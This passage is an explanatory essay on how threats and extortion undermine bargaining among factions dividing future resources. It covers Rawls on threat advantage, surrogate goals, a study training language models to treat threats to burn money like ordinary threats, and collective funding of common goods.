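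Such formulas may predict what bargainers will accept, but that doesn't make the result fair. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes Rawls's view that a fair agreement must remove the bargaining advantages people have acquired over time, and that "threat advantage" is no basis for political justice. If Rawls is right, the 95% has no moral standing, even though A agreed to it and preferred it to the alternative. Under a settlement based on his view, every negotiation would start from what each faction is entitled to, regardless of how it could threaten the others.

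### Why wide concern invites extortion

Threats can work against factions with parochial values. Christiano describes a faction with 1% of the world that threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half. If the others believe the threat and can't stop it, they do better to keep half than to lose everything. They could make the same threat in return, but it would be less frightening because the small faction has only its 1% to lose. A faction that would prefer an empty world has nothing to lose.

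But an extortionist can threaten a parochial faction only if it can reach that faction's domain, so strong enough defences would keep the faction safe. They wouldn't protect a faction with whole-world values, because the extortionist can do the damage in its own domain, with resources it is free to use as it likes under the settlement. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of Bob, who cares a great deal about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will spend on things he considers worthless. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

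Wide concern also lets someone put pressure on many factions with one threat. Baumann notes that a threat to kill somebody puts pressure on her whole family. If seven out of ten factions care about animals, Alice can put pressure on all seven by threatening to cage animals.

Forethought says it hasn't studied threats in depth and that little has been published on them, partly because researchers fear that spreading the ideas would make threats more likely. It still thinks threats could undo much of its optimism about trade. Even if nobody carried out a threat, people with good values might be less willing to make threats and so lose most of their resources to people who made them freely. A newsletter reader asked whether the problem would fade if there were moral truths and people became better at finding them. Forethought replied that many people might still not act on those truths.

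A could resolve never to pay. This works if B believes it and wants only the money. If B doesn't believe it, B goes ahead with the cruelty, possibly to discourage other factions from refusing to pay. B can make resolutions too. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the ability to make binding commitments can help AI systems cooperate, but it can also let several of them lock in incompatible demands.

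Baumann proposes a stranger defence, which he calls a surrogate goal. In his example, a woman who fears for her life makes herself care intensely that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across ever exists. If the change is credible, people who would have threatened to kill her can threaten to make the sphere instead. She may still pay them, but if she refuses and they carry out the threat, they make the sphere rather than kill her. Baumann admits that people would find it hard to change their goals like this, and thinks the idea is more realistic for AI systems.

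Oesterheld and colleagues tried it with language models, using 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly threat to burn money. They wanted a model to give in to both kinds equally often. Instructing the model to do so worked poorly. Training it worked much better, as did a procedure that first translated the threat to burn money into an ordinary threat and then asked the model, in a fresh context, how to respond.

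If A gave its AI negotiator such a surrogate goal, B could threaten to burn one of its own units. If A refused to give in, A's total would be 5 instead of −5, and B's would still be 4. If A gave in, it would still lose two units. A surrogate goal therefore protects what a faction cares about in the world but does little to protect its share.

A settlement could ban threats, but Forethought isn't sure that the factions would all agree to a legal system that reliably prevented them, or that such a system would last. Parochial factions with strong defences would have little to fear from threats and might expect to profit from them. B could also insist that it enjoys the practice for its own sake, and the rules would then have to treat its demand as an ordinary offer to trade.

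### When the factions already agree

Keeping to separate domains can also leave factions worse off when they share some values and aren't in conflict. In Forethought's example of a million galaxy owners, all of them would be a thousand times better off by their own standards if they gave up their simulations of themselves and funded the common good together, and they could do this without becoming less selfish.

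If *n* equal owners each value the common good *r* times less than their private one, joint funding multiplies the total value each receives by *n*/*r*, so they gain only if *n* exceeds *r*. With 500 owners and an *r* of 1,000, each would lose half the value they had before.

Forethought also considers ten billion people who each have $10,000 and value a dollar's worth of simulations five billion times as much as a dollar's worth of the common good. Acting alone, each person spends $400 on basic needs, the rest on simulations, and nothing on the common good. If they act together, they each spend $100 on basic needs and $9,900 on the common good. The result doesn't hold for people who give a fixed fraction of their wealth to shared causes regardless of what those causes achieve, and Forethought thinks most people now behave roughly this way.

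A group that acts together on what its members all value may also be easier to threaten with something they all dislike. Forethought still expects most such groups to benefit overall. It is less sure about people who care mainly about preventing the worst outcomes, since they would face the risk of threats while gaining less from the goods everyone else provided.
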